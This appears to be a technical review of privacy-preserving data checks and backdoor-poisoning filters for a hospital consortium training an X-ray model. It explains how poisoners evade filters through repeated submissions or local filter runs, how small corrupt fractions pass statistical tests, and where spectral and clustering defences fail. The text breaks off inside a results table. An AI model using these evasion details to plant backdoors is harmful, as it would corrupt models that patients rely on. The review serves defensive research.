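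The number of attempts needed is a bigger obstacle. The theorems assume a fixed filter and unlimited attempts without penalty, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that real systems throttle or suspend users whose inputs they flag. Their redesigned attacks trigger between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags, though some need many more attempts in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that such stealthy attacks can use millions of unflagged attempts for every hundred flagged ones. A hospital that submits a dataset a few times a year can't make nearly that many attempts.

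An attacker who has the filter may not need the accept-or-reject answers, because it can run the filter itself. To make poisoned text that secretly promotes a target such as the United Kingdom, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) screened each sample with about 100 search patterns and three passes by a language-model judge, and discarded any sample that either flagged. The five hospitals can all read the agreed code, so a hostile one can do the same. It needs answers only for the parts of the check that depend on something it lacks, such as the average of the other hospitals' data or a secret threshold.

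There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which someone repeatedly submitted data to a working gate and counted the attempts needed to get poison through. The closest is *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), which tested a filter in front of a malware detector that retrains on a feed of new files. The filter removed 95.6 per cent of the heavily altered poison and kept 84.5 per cent of the clean data. The subtlest poison, which did the most harm, consisted of harmful files labelled harmless, with two extra entries in their list of imported functions. It reduced the share of malware that the detector caught to 86 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for two other alterations. These figures don't measure how an attacker fares after a string of rejections, and the evidence on that is still the theory and the experiments on spam and similar classifiers.

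### How a held-out set wears out

In some checks, the enclave trains a trial model with the contributed data and accepts the data if the model does well enough on a held-out set, which is kept out of training and used to measure the model. Each accept-or-reject answer reveals something about the held-out set, so a contributor who keeps adjusting its data in response will end up fitting the data to that set's quirks.

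This can happen without any bad intent. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could really be right more than half the time. They then imitated an analyst who keeps only the features whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets. With 500 such features, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on the held-out set.

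*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate version for machine-learning competitions, where the held-out labels are secret. The attacker submits k random guesses at the n labels, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote beats chance by order √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task. The attack uses only whether each score is above or below half, so accept-or-reject answers would be enough. By a rough calculation, 400 guesses at 4,000 labels give an apparent accuracy of 57 per cent. A hospital would find this harder than a competitor does, because it submits training records and can influence the model's predictions only indirectly.

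Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable held-out set, managed by an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity that an analyst wants to check, such as a model's accuracy, it compares the training data with the held-out data. If the two values differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with noise added and deducts one from a budget, B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer up to then is within τ of the truth for m questions, provided that the size of the held-out set is at least of order

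(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask many as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the proof's constants are so large that 1,000 questions, with a budget of 10, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, would require about 69 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings with 10,000 held-out records, and the overfitting disappeared.

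They also have a result for plain yes-or-no answers, which fits an acceptance gate better. Suppose that any given worthless dataset would have probability p of passing by luck. If its owner sees at most B acceptances, the probability that attempt number i passes by luck is at most

p × [C(i,0) + C(i,1) + … + C(i,B)],

where C(i,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of i. For a gate that closes after the first acceptance, B is 1, and by the twentieth attempt the probability is at most 21p. That isn't much worse than twenty independent tries, because until the gate accepts, every answer is the same. If the owner also watches other hospitals' verdicts on the same held-out set and sees up to five acceptances, the factor is 21,700. For p = 1/10,000, the bound then guarantees nothing. This is a decent argument for telling each hospital only its own result.

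The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. After k submissions scored against n labels, its error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The error of ordinary scoring can grow like √(k/n), and no method can get below the order of √(log(k)/n). With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the formula for ordinary scoring by ten and raises the Ladder's by about 11 per cent. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original scoring.

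In a data gate, the equivalent rule would accept a contribution only if it improved the best model so far by some margin. That would turn away a small clinic whose 500 good records help, but by less than that margin. Who counts as one contributor also matters. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of held-out records the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and a hospital group with several legal entities might hold several accounts.

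All these bounds limit the chance that a dataset passes the test by luck. They don't help against a harmful dataset that meets the test's criteria, such as one with the bright-square backdoor.

### What the remedies cost

Chang and colleagues require each party to load its data before anyone reveals the tests. A party that pretends its network has failed and asks for a rerun must use the same data. Under this rule, the five hospitals would upload their sealed contributions and publish the hashes, then read the tests, and then decide whether to release the keys. This is better than committing after reading the tests, when a hospital could already have adapted its data to them.

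The rule works best the first time, because everyone will know the tests if the consortium uses them again next year. An attacker can also lower the risk of detection by changing little. In a simulation by Chang and colleagues that altered values by the smallest possible amount, the data failed even the most sensitive tests only when about 5 per cent of it was corrupt. The 400 scans with the bright square are only 1 per cent. The honest hospital that recorded heights in inches can't correct them, because if the consortium lets it submit again, it has to let the hostile hospital submit again too. The rule also doesn't protect against a participant who chooses tests to learn about the data.

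The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts, which works against both abuses. Three verdicts can narrow a mean between 0 and 100 only to a range of 12.5. The limit has to apply to the total number of attempts, because a participant allowed one test a month can still find the mean to within 0.1 in ten months. Someone also has to count the attempts. In Citadel++, the data owners could do this, because each new session needs fresh keys from them. The drawback is that hospitals with messy data may use up their three attempts on unrelated export errors.

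Chang and colleagues suggest approving a curated list of tests. Their example is a proof that a population's mean age is below 150, which reveals nothing because it is always true. The list must fix the thresholds as well as the kinds of test. If it permits "mean age below x" for any x, the binary search can still find the mean. Useful tests will still reveal something, because a test can't catch bad data if every dataset passes it.

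**Adding noise.** The sparse vector technique is a differentially private way to answer a series of threshold tests. It adds random noise to the threshold and to each measured value, and reports only whether each noisy value is above or below the noisy threshold. Only the "above" answers add to the total privacy loss.

The noise can be small for statistics on a whole dataset. Replacing one patient out of 40,000 moves the mean age by at most 0.0025 years. With ε = 0.1 and a single "above" answer allowed, the standard version adds noise with a scale of 0.05 years to the threshold and 0.1 years to each value. This would hardly affect a check that the mean age is below 70. But the same noise amounts to thousands of years on the sum of all the ages, enough to defeat the differencing attack on one patient's age. For a group of only 50 patients, the scales would be 40 and 80 years, and the check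 would be useless.

The hospital's mean patient age is still exposed. A participant can test whether it is above 99, then 98, and so on down until the first "above" answer, and the "below" answers along the way use none of the privacy budget. The noise shifts the result by perhaps a year. Differential privacy protects individual patients, not aggregates, so a bank that wants to hide its default rate needs one of the other remedies.

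Noise can help a poisoner. If it lets a bad dataset through one time in ten, and each submission gets fresh noise, the chance that at least one of twenty submissions gets through is 88 per cent. So a noisy gate also needs a limit on attempts. It needs careful review too, because the sparse vector technique is easy to get wrong. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, prove that a family of published variants does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, and Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, conclude that most variants are not private.

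The enclave can run ten tests and release a single answer, which is one bit instead of ten. It can also give one verdict for all five hospitals together, so that a rejection doesn't show whose data failed. But then one careless hospital blocks the other four, and a hostile one can stop the project at any time by sending bad data. Rerunning the checks with a different hospital left out each time is the obvious way to find whose data failed, but this is differencing applied to hospitals, and it reveals what the combined verdict was meant to hide.

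### Telling an honest contributor what went wrong

A bare "reject" is nearly useless to the hospital with heights in inches. The hospital would fix the problem in minutes if the enclave reported "height: 94 per cent of values below the permitted range". Such messages would also help an attacker. Suppose the gate has a secret upper limit, somewhere between 0 and 100, for each of ten fields. With a single combined verdict, the attacker has to search for the limits one field at a time, which takes about 100 submissions for a precision of 0.1. If the enclave names the fields that failed, the attacker can search for all ten limits at once, which takes only ten submissions.

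The conflict is milder for tests that use only the contributor's own data and public limits. The hostile hospital can already run those tests itself, so it learns nothing new from a detailed reason, and no other hospital's data leak if only the contributor receives the message. Every hospital can also run these tests before it seals its data and save its attempts for the other tests.

The difficulty remains for tests, such as duplicate checks and comparisons with the pool's average, that use a secret threshold, a held-out set or the other hospitals' records. Explaining why data failed one of these tests could reveal other people's data or show a poisoner how to adjust theirs. The safest policy is probably to give one combined verdict for these tests, allow few attempts, and accept that some honest hospitals will fail without learning why.

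## Measured cost of schema, range and statistics checks on sealed data

The checks that leak the least information compare one hospital's records with published limits. They are also the easiest to write, and several research groups have built prototypes that run them, or similar ones, on data that outsiders cannot read. The groups' measurements show that the checks take little computation, but there is much less evidence about which problems they catch.

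### From column names to distributions

The five hospitals would probably start with a schema, a document that lists the columns each file must have and what each column may contain. The schema check confirms that each file has exactly those columns. A type check confirms that the age column holds whole numbers and the date column holds dates. A range check compares each value with fixed limits. If adults' heights must lie between 120 and 220 centimetres, the check catches a hospital that records them in inches. A range check on weight misses a hospital that uses pounds, because 150 is also a plausible weight in kilograms.

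If a hospital exports 3,000 patients' records twice, a uniqueness check finds the duplicates when both copies have the same patient number, but not when a new records system has given each copy its own number. A check for missing values counts blanks, so it misses unknown ages that the hospital has filled in as 50. A range check misses them too, because 50 is a plausible age.

Other checks test a whole column at once. In the simplest, a hospital declares statistics in advance, such as 40,000 records, a mean age of 61 and pneumonia in 10 per cent of patients, and the enclave recomputes them. A mismatch reveals a cut-off upload or the wrong file. A poisoned file will still pass if the hospital calculated the statistics from it.

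The remaining checks compare a column with a reference, which can be another hospital's data or a published distribution such as a census. Chang and colleagues use these standard tests in HOLMES:

- **The t-test** compares two means. It divides their difference by the standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance: (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂), where x̄ is a mean, s² a variance and N a number of records. The z-test is the same, but for known variances.
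- **The F-test** compares two variances through their ratio, s₁²/s₂².
- **The chi-squared test** compares a whole distribution with a reference. It sorts the records into buckets, such as ten-year age groups, and adds up (countⱼ − Npⱼ)² / (Npⱼ), where pⱼ is the share that the reference predicts for bucket j.

The data fail if the result exceeds a critical value, which the parties usually set so that data matching the reference would fail 5 per cent of the time. For the t-test on large samples, Chang and colleagues use 1.645. A t-test on weight would catch the hospital that uses pounds, because its mean would be more than twice the other hospitals'.

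### Rules that run in an enclave

Chakraborty, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors*, describe a "data-blind" check for city sensors such as air-quality monitors. The data's owner uploads the data and a schema, an assessor uploads a configuration file for that kind of data, and an enclave computes six scores from 0 to 1:

1. Regularity: how evenly spaced a sensor's reports are.
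2. Outliers: the share of gaps between reports that are not extreme.
3. Duplicates: the share of reports that don't repeat another report from the same sensor at the same time.
4. Mandatory fields: the share of reports that contain every required field.
5. Unknown fields: the share of reports without any field that the schema doesn't list.
6. Formats: the share of reports whose values have the declared data type.

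Only the regularity score needs much explaining. Let e be the difference between a gap and the most common gap, divided by the most common gap. Then

regularity = (sum of 1 − 2e over gaps with e ≤ 0.5) / (number of gaps with e ≤ 0.5 + sum of 2e over gaps with e > 0.5).

Suppose a sensor has 99 gaps of exactly 60 seconds and then an outage of an hour. For the outage, e is 59, so the score is 99 / (99 + 118), or 0.46. The outlier score divides each gap's deviation by the median deviation, which is zero here, so the outlier score is undefined. An analyst working on open data would see the error and fix the program, but in an enclave the agreed code has to handle the case from the start. If the ordinary gaps varied by a second or so, the outlier score would be 0.99. The outage would then roughly halve the first score but barely lower the outlier score, which matters when setting the pass mark.

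The list leaves out accuracy because Chakraborty and colleagues require that the enclave can compute every score from the data and the schema alone. Measuring accuracy takes more information, such as a reference dataset or knowledge of how the sensor normally behaves. A broken thermometer that reports 20 degrees every minute can therefore get a perfect score on all six. Enclaves don't impose this restriction, so the five hospitals could load a public X-ray collection into theirs as a reference.

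The schema is another weak point because the data owner being assessed supplies it. An owner can pass the mandatory-field check by making few fields mandatory. The hospitals could prevent this by writing one schema for everyone.

A smart-city data exchange uses the method, runs the enclave itself and sends the reports to city administrators and government agencies. This shows that a blind check can work as a routine service. But Chakraborty and colleagues give no running times and no count of the faulty sensors found using the scores.

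The closest measurements of running time come from SPARTA, a system built to make decisions from confidential records, such as which patients should get a vaccine first. Marangone, Nemmi and colleagues describe it in *A Secure, Confidential, and Verifiable Decision Support System* (2025, revised 2026). SPARTA runs in Intel SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Users write the decision as a table in which each row is a rule and each column is a condition, such as "age at least 60". An acceptance rule such as "height between 120 and 220" has the same form, so the timings should carry over fairly well.

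Running time grew in proportion to the number of records (tested from 1,000 to 16,000), columns (1 to 28) and rules (100 to 1,500). In a larger test, the enclave applied a four-rule table to a million patient records in about half a second. At that rate, the five hospitals' 200,000 records would take about a tenth of a second. Encrypting each record with its own key, instead of one key for all, added at most 80 milliseconds. The gap in running time between the enclave and an unprotected run on the same machine stayed stable as the data grew.

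Marangone and colleagues also cut memory use by 77 to 84 per cent by loading only the fields that the rules need (6 of 38 in the case of patients). A check on ages and heights could likewise leave the X-rays on disk.

### Statements that outsiders can verify

The other hospitals also need evidence that a check ran on the right data. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, tried to provide such evidence without an enclave. Their verifier might be a buyer who receives a model but not its training data, and wants to know whether the required share of the hand X-rays in that data came from female patients. The buyer trains many models, some on data with the required share and some on data without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their first-layer weights, and applies this classifier to the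 model it received.

The classifier makes mistakes, so Duddu and colleagues combine it with a slower cryptographic method. Two servers that must not collude each receive a random-looking share of the data, and together they compute the property and retrain the model. The buyer chooses which kind of mistake to hold at 5 per cent. If it limits wrong acceptances, a rejected seller can appeal to the cryptographic check. If it limits wrong rejections, it spot-checks some of the models it accepted. If 5 of 100 accepted models were wrongly accepted, rechecking 20 has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

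An enclave can compute simple statistics, such as the number of female patients, directly from the data. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves to sign "property cards", which state facts about a dataset such as the distribution of an attribute. Anyone can verify the signature later, even if the data's owner is offline. Duddu and colleagues argue that this takes much less computation than cryptographic proof. Proving a single pass of training for logistic regression, one of the simplest models, took 72 seconds on 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each. For facts that no program can compute from the file, such as where the records came from, Laminator relies on certificates from outside bodies that the verifier trusts.

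Laminator keeps the data inside the enclave's memory. If each scan takes 10 megabytes, the five hospitals' pool is 2 terabytes and won't fit there. The training program has to fetch records in random order from a disk that the machine's owner controls, and the owner could swap a record between the check and the training. An ordinary hash of the file doesn't help much, because it depends on reading everything in order. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an incremental multiset hash, a fingerprint that the enclave updates one record at a time and that comes out the same in any order. The implementation on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations.

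In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) want to prove that every participant ran an agreed preparation step, such as removing personal information, when each participant's training data stay at its own site. Each step produces a signed record with hashes of its input, code and output. An auditor, who never sees the data, then links these records into a chain. The output hash of the cleaning step has to match the input hash of the training step, so a participant can't skip the cleaning, or clean one file and train on another, without breaking the chain.

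The steps run in what Guo and colleagues call exclaves. An exclave stops the machine's operator from changing a computation but lets the operator read everything in it except a signing key, which is held in a separate security processor. A side-channel attack on the memory therefore gives the operator no new information. Exclaves would suit checks that a hospital runs on its own records, which it can read anyway, but not checks on a pool that includes other hospitals' records. Real exclaves need firmware changes that only the chip's manufacturer can make, so the experiments used AMD's existing enclaves and a software stand-in for the security processor.

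ExclaveFL trained six models with four data providers 5 to 11 per cent more slowly than an unprotected system. Its cleaning step used a small model to remove toxic passages from Wikipedia text, which took 257 seconds for each provider and added 2 per cent to the training time of GPT-2, a small language model. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, but hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds, so one such machine would need about 23 minutes to hash 2 terabytes of scans. Verifying disk integrity during reading also cut the disk's sequential speed by 62 per cent. For range checks and simple statistics on a pool with images, the hospitals would probably spend far more time reading and hashing the files than running the checks.

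### The same tests without special hardware

HOLMES runs distribution tests by cryptography alone. In ordinary MPC, all the parties work together on every step of every calculation, and the running time grows at least with the square of the number of parties. Chang and colleagues noticed that most of the work in these tests concerns one party's data at a time. A hospital can compute its own mean age and then only has to prove that it did so correctly. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another party that a calculation is right without revealing the inputs. The protocol goes as follows:

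1. Each hospital loads its data twice, once as random-looking shares for MPC and once as commitments for the proofs. After that it can't change either copy.
2. The hospitals reveal the tests they want.
3. They check that the two copies match. Together they pick a random number β, and compare a fingerprint of each copy, r + Σ xₖβᵏ, where the xₖ are the data and r is a random number that hides them. Copies that differ will almost certainly give different fingerprints.
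4. Each hospital proves its statistics to each of the others. Different pairs can do this at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of hospitals.
5. MPC does the small amount of work that involves several hospitals' data, such as comparing two proven means.

Tests on several attributes at once need more computation. A chi-squared test on age, job, marital status and education in bank customers' records needed 37,500 buckets, one for every combination. When the data is visible, a program adds one to the right bucket for each customer. In a cryptographic protocol, updating only that bucket would reveal the customer's details, so the straightforward method updates all 37,500 buckets for every customer. This takes about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day.

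HOLMES replaces the buckets with a sketch, a much smaller summary. Let xⱼ = countⱼ − Npⱼ be the discrepancy in bucket j. The test needs the sum of the xⱼ². HOLMES gives each bucket a random sign rⱼ, either +1 or −1, and computes the single total S = Σ rⱼxⱼ. Squaring it gives

S² = Σ xⱼ² + Σ rⱼrₖxⱼxₖ (the second sum over all pairs with j ≠ k).

Each product rⱼrₖ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the second sum averages to zero over many choices of signs, and the average of S² approaches the number the test needs. Chang and colleagues used 200 sets of signs, which brought the approximation to within a factor of about 1.1. Each customer requires 200 updates instead of 37,500.

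The sketch leaves out the division by Npⱼ in the standard chi-squared test, which makes it less sensitive to small groups. Suppose the expected count in a bucket, based on the reference, is ten customers, and the data contain none. That adds 100 to the sum, while chance alone typically adds about 10,000 in a bucket with 10,000 expected customers. In the standard test, these contributions are 10 and 1. The sketch might therefore fail to detect that a bank left out a small minority entirely.

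Chang and colleagues timed HOLMES on a bank's telemarketing records with 21 attributes, for two parties with 41,188 records each:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Loading the data for the proofs | 0.27 |
| Range checks on all attributes | 5.40 |
| Chi-squared test on age | 0.76 |
| Chi-squared test on age, job, marital status and education together | 22.3 |
| Mean, variance and t-test on call length | 0.12 |
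| Checking that the two copies match | Under 0.01 |
| Total for 82,376 records | 29.19 |

Ordinary MPC took 77 to 264 times as long, depending on the number of parties. The set-up closest to the five hospitals had six parties with 100,000 records each. A range check took 17 seconds in HOLMES and 15 minutes in ordinary MPC. A four-attribute chi-squared test took just under 5 minutes in HOLMES and 10 hours in ordinary MPC.

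Chang and colleagues did not compare HOLMES with an enclave, but an enclave should be far faster because the processor works on unencrypted records. The four-attribute test on 82,376 records needs one addition per record, which takes milliseconds in total. But a host that can observe which parts of memory the enclave accesses might work out which bucket each customer belongs in. The enclave can prevent this by updating every bucket for every record, as the slow cryptographic method does. This requires about 3.1 billion additions, which an ordinary processor can still do in seconds.

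For simple tests, though, the difference in speed may not matter much. A consortium that trains a model once a year can wait 29 seconds, or even an hour, and HOLMES doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. The case for an enclave is stronger when a check has to train a model on the data, because training under MPC is much slower than running these tests.

### How much tampering the tests tolerate

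None of these timings measures how much bad data the checks catch, so a faster system is not necessarily a better one. Marangone and colleagues assume that the data providers are honest. Guo and colleagues do not attempt to detect data poisoned before training began, so their signed chain can prove that the toxicity filter ran but not how much it missed.

HOLMES is the exception, because Chang and colleagues also measured how much altered data its tests let through. They drew 40,000 values from a normal distribution with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, and split them at random into an honest half and a corrupted half. They then changed some values in the corrupted half by one unit each, always upwards for the t-test and z-test and in either direction for the others. The data failed the chi-squared tests once about 5 per cent of the values had changed, the t-test and z-test at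 around 10 per cent, and the F-test at about 13 per cent.

These percentages depend partly on chance. The standard error of the difference in means between two halves of 20,000 values each is 10 × √(2/20,000), or 0.1. Adding one unit to a share f of the values in one half raises its mean by f, so if the halves had started with equal means, the t-test would have failed only at about 16 per cent. The corrupted half probably started with a slightly higher mean. Chang and colleagues saw the opposite in the bank records, where the first changes sometimes made the two halves more alike. A hostile hospital that knows the reference can calculate how much it can change its data without failing the test. The chi-squared figure also comes from a favourable case, because the reference distribution came from the same dataset. A hospital's patients would not match a census that closely.

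Suppose one of the five hospitals has 40,000 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, and the enclave compares their mean age with a fixed reference. The standard error is 18/√40,000, or 0.09 years. If the hospital adds ten years to the ages of 400 patients (1 per cent), the mean rises by 0.1 years, or 1.1 standard errors. This is below the critical value of 1.645, so the false ages pass. The test would catch the hospital at about 590 false ages. If it instead added ten years to 200 ages and subtracted ten from another 200, the mean wouldn't change and the variance would rise by only 0.3 per cent. An F-test against another hospital of the same size would detect only a variance difference of about 1.7 per cent or more.

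If an honest hospital's patients are on average half a year older than the reference, the difference is 5.6 standard errors and the test rejects the hospital's data. With this many records, a significance test rejects data over harmless differences between hospitals and still misses hundreds of invented values. The hospitals would do better to agree on a margin, such as letting mean ages differ from the reference by up to two years. But a hospital whose mean age matches the reference could then add ten years to the ages of 20 per cent of its patients and still pass.

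Because the tests take little compute, a consortium may also be tempted to run many of them. If it tested 21 independent attributes at the 5 per cent level, an honest hospital would fail at least one test about 66 per cent of the time. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, the hospitals would have to raise the critical value for each test from 1.645 to about 2.8. The hostile hospital could then change about 2.5 per cent of its ages by ten years, up from 1.5 per cent.

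Speeding up the tests can also make them less sensitive. To save time, HOLMES can test a random subset of the records, but Chang and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy. If the hospitals tested 4,000 ages instead of 40,000, the standard error would roughly triple, and changes to as many as 4.7 per cent of the ages would typically pass.

HOLMES leaves the choice of tests to its users, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to determine which tests an application needs. Tests on age, height and weight can't detect the bright-square backdoor, because the attack doesn't change those fields. Relabelling 400 pneumonia scans as healthy does change the diagnosis column, and in a hospital with 4,000 pneumonia cases it lowers the pneumonia rate from 10 per cent to 9, a drop of nearly seven standard errors. A test would detect this if anyone knew what the hospital's rate should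 be, but honest hospitals could easily differ by more than one percentage point. The clean-label version of the attack leaves every label correct, so it doesn't change any numbers in the table.

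## Experiments with filters that look for poison in a model's internal representations

A filter for backdoors has to work on the images or texts themselves. The best-known filters do so indirectly, by training a model on the suspect data and then looking for poison in the numbers the model computes from each record.

### Why outlier removal fails on raw data

A filter that removes the records farthest from their label's average, like the one Steinhardt and colleagues analysed, misses image backdoors because a trigger is tiny compared with the differences between ordinary images. For scans of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 at each pixel, the typical squared distance from the average is about 4,096 × 0.2², or 164. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a mid-grey background adds about 2. Even if every pixel varied independently, the squared distance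 would have a standard deviation of about 3.6, and it varies far more in real scans, where whole regions are lighter or darker together.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried a more sensitive method directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. The signal was still too weak, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around during training.

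In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor in film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. A filter that removes reviews with unusual words would catch these, but it would also remove reviews that contain misspellings or the names of obscure actors.

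A trained network gives a better measure of what is unusual. Each layer turns a record into a list of numbers, called activations, and the later layers mostly keep what helps to predict the label. A trigger that always comes with the same label helps a lot with this, so training tends to amplify it. When Tran and colleagues planted cars among the cats in CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the cats' activations, which measures the spread in the most variable direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

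### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues built their filter on this observation. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the activations R(xᵢ) of every record xᵢ from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract their mean, R̄.
4. Find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the activations vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared position along that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
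6. Remove the highest scorers from each label. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records that the defender expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining records.

Suppose ten scans are labeled "healthy" and the network computes two activations for each. Two clean scans lie at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two poisoned scans lie at (10, 0) because the first activation responds to the square. The mean of all ten is (2, 0). After the mean is subtracted, the squares of the first activation add up to 168 and those of the second to 8, so v points along the first. Each poisoned scan scores (10 − 2)² = 64, and each clean scan scores 1 or 9. A defender who expects two poisoned scans removes the three with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned scans and one clean scan.

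In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. The network trained on this data gave triggered images the attacker's label between 74 and 99.9 per cent of the time. One round of removal left at most 57 poisoned images, and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, the network gave triggered images that label about as often as a network trained without poison. But they chose to report the layer where the filter removed the most poison, and an operator who can't see the data can't choose a layer that way.

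They also prove that the filter is sure to separate clean from poisoned records if the two groups' average activations are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. Here ε is the poisoned fraction of the records with a given label, and σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of each group's activations in any direction. In the five hospitals' pool, the 400 scans with the bright square are 0.22 per cent of the roughly 180,000 labelled "healthy", so the averages must be 52σ apart to meet the condition. The same 400 are 1.1 per cent of the hostile hospital's own "healthy" scans, which reduces the distance to 23σ. The code should therefore probably score each hospital's records separately, even if the network trains on the whole pool. The filter may also work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

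### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues use the same kind of trained network but split each label's records into two groups instead of ranking them. Their program takes the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and runs k-means, which assigns each record to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99 per cent of the poisoned records ended up in a different group from the clean records.

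K-means returns two groups even when all the data are clean, so the program needs another test to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** Clean data tend to split roughly in half. If the defender believes that at most 10 per cent of a label can be poisoned, a group smaller than that is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how cleanly the records fall into two groups. They suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 if no trusted data are available to set one.
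- **Retraining.** The program trains a new model without the suspicious group and has it classify that group. If it gives the records some other label more often than their own, the group counts as poison.

The silhouette cut-off seems unreliable. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, many clean image sets scored higher than sets containing backdoor images.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues intended a person to confirm any poisoning detected by these tests before acting on it, so they also produce a mosaic and an average image of each group. In their traffic-sign example, the mosaic of a group labelled "speed limit" plainly shows stop signs with sticky notes on them. That check isn't possible inside an enclave, where nobody can see the mosaic.

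### What SPECTRE and SCAn add

Spectral signatures can fail when clean records vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If the second activation in the ten-scan example were 10 times as large, the clean scans would lie at (±1, ±10), and the second activation would become the direction of greatest spread. The clean scans would then score 100 and the poisoned scans 0, so the filter would remove three clean scans and keep all the poisoned ones.

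*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10. With 125 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, a one-pixel trigger worked 63 per cent of the time without a filter and 83 per cent of the time after filtering with spectral signatures. The filter had removed clean images, which increased the share of poisoned ones.

SPECTRE first estimates the mean and spread of the clean records from the mixed data, using robust statistics that a small group of outliers can't shift far. It then rescales the activations so that clean records vary equally in every direction. In the example, this divides the second activation by 10 and restores the original scores. SPECTRE also scores records along every direction instead of just one, giving more weight to the directions with the most remaining spread. This helps when an attacker uses several triggers.

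In nine versions of the pixel attack, SPECTRE reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.2 per cent or less. It also found all the poison in nine clean-label attacks. In the three smallest of these, which had 62 poisoned images each, spectral signatures found none.

The robust estimate needs far more records than dimensions, but Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 images per class, each with 4,096 activations. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most, and automatically chooses how many to keep. With the number fixed at 20, it removed none of the poison in at least one attack.

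Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed SCAn, which compares labels with one another, in *Demon in the Variant*. SCAn models each record's activations as a fixed part for its label plus a variable part, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same pattern for every label. It learns this pattern from a small clean dataset. For each label, it then tests whether the activations fit two centres much better than one, and it flags labels whose test scores are far above the others'. Tang and colleagues designed it for an attack that makes the activations of poisoned records blend in with those of clean ones and defeats activation clustering.

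As published, SCAn can't flag anything in the five hospitals' data because the data have only two labels. Its last step takes the absolute difference between each label's test score and the median score, then divides it by 1.4826 times the median of those differences. It flags a label if the result exceeds 7.39. With two labels, the median is halfway between the scores, so the differences are equal and both results are 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the data contain. The hospitals would need more labels, such as separate diagnoses, or a different threshold rule. They would also have to assume that healthy and diseased lungs vary in the same way.

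All four filters assume that poison separates from clean data somewhere in the model's activations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can prevent this separation.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent test for the hospitals is in Tamang's (2026) *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, because it uses chest X-rays altered with a white square near the corner. The dataset had 4,708 X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", and Tamang also tested CIFAR-10 for comparison. Tamang gave the altered images the target label and trained five networks for each setting. The fourth column below gives the probability that the spectral signatures method scores a random poisoned image above a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

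| Data | Poison in the dataset | Poison within the target label | Spectral signatures | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
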